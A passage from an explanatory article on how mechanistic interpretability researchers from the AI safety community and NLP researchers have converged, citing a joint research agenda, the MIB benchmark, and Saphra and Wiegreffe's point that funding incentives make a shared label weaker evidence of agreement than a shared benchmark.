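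Critics and defenders have also written together. Casper and Nanda co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a research agenda published in a peer-reviewed journal in September 2025, with Geiger, Joseph Miller, David Bau, whose group produced the ROME paper, and others. Its two lead authors, Sharkey and Chughtai, worked at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, so the paper is better evidence of agreement within the safety community than between that community and NLP researchers. The MIB benchmark, which Belinkov and Wiegreffe helped create, is stronger evidence of agreement with NLP researchers.

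Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute part of the convergence to incentives. Charities associated with effective altruism have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and students are eager to work on it, so NLP researchers have good reasons to adopt the label whatever they think of the methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that some of this money could disappear if safety researchers lose interest. Adopting the same label is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than adopting the same benchmark, which holds both sides to the same test.
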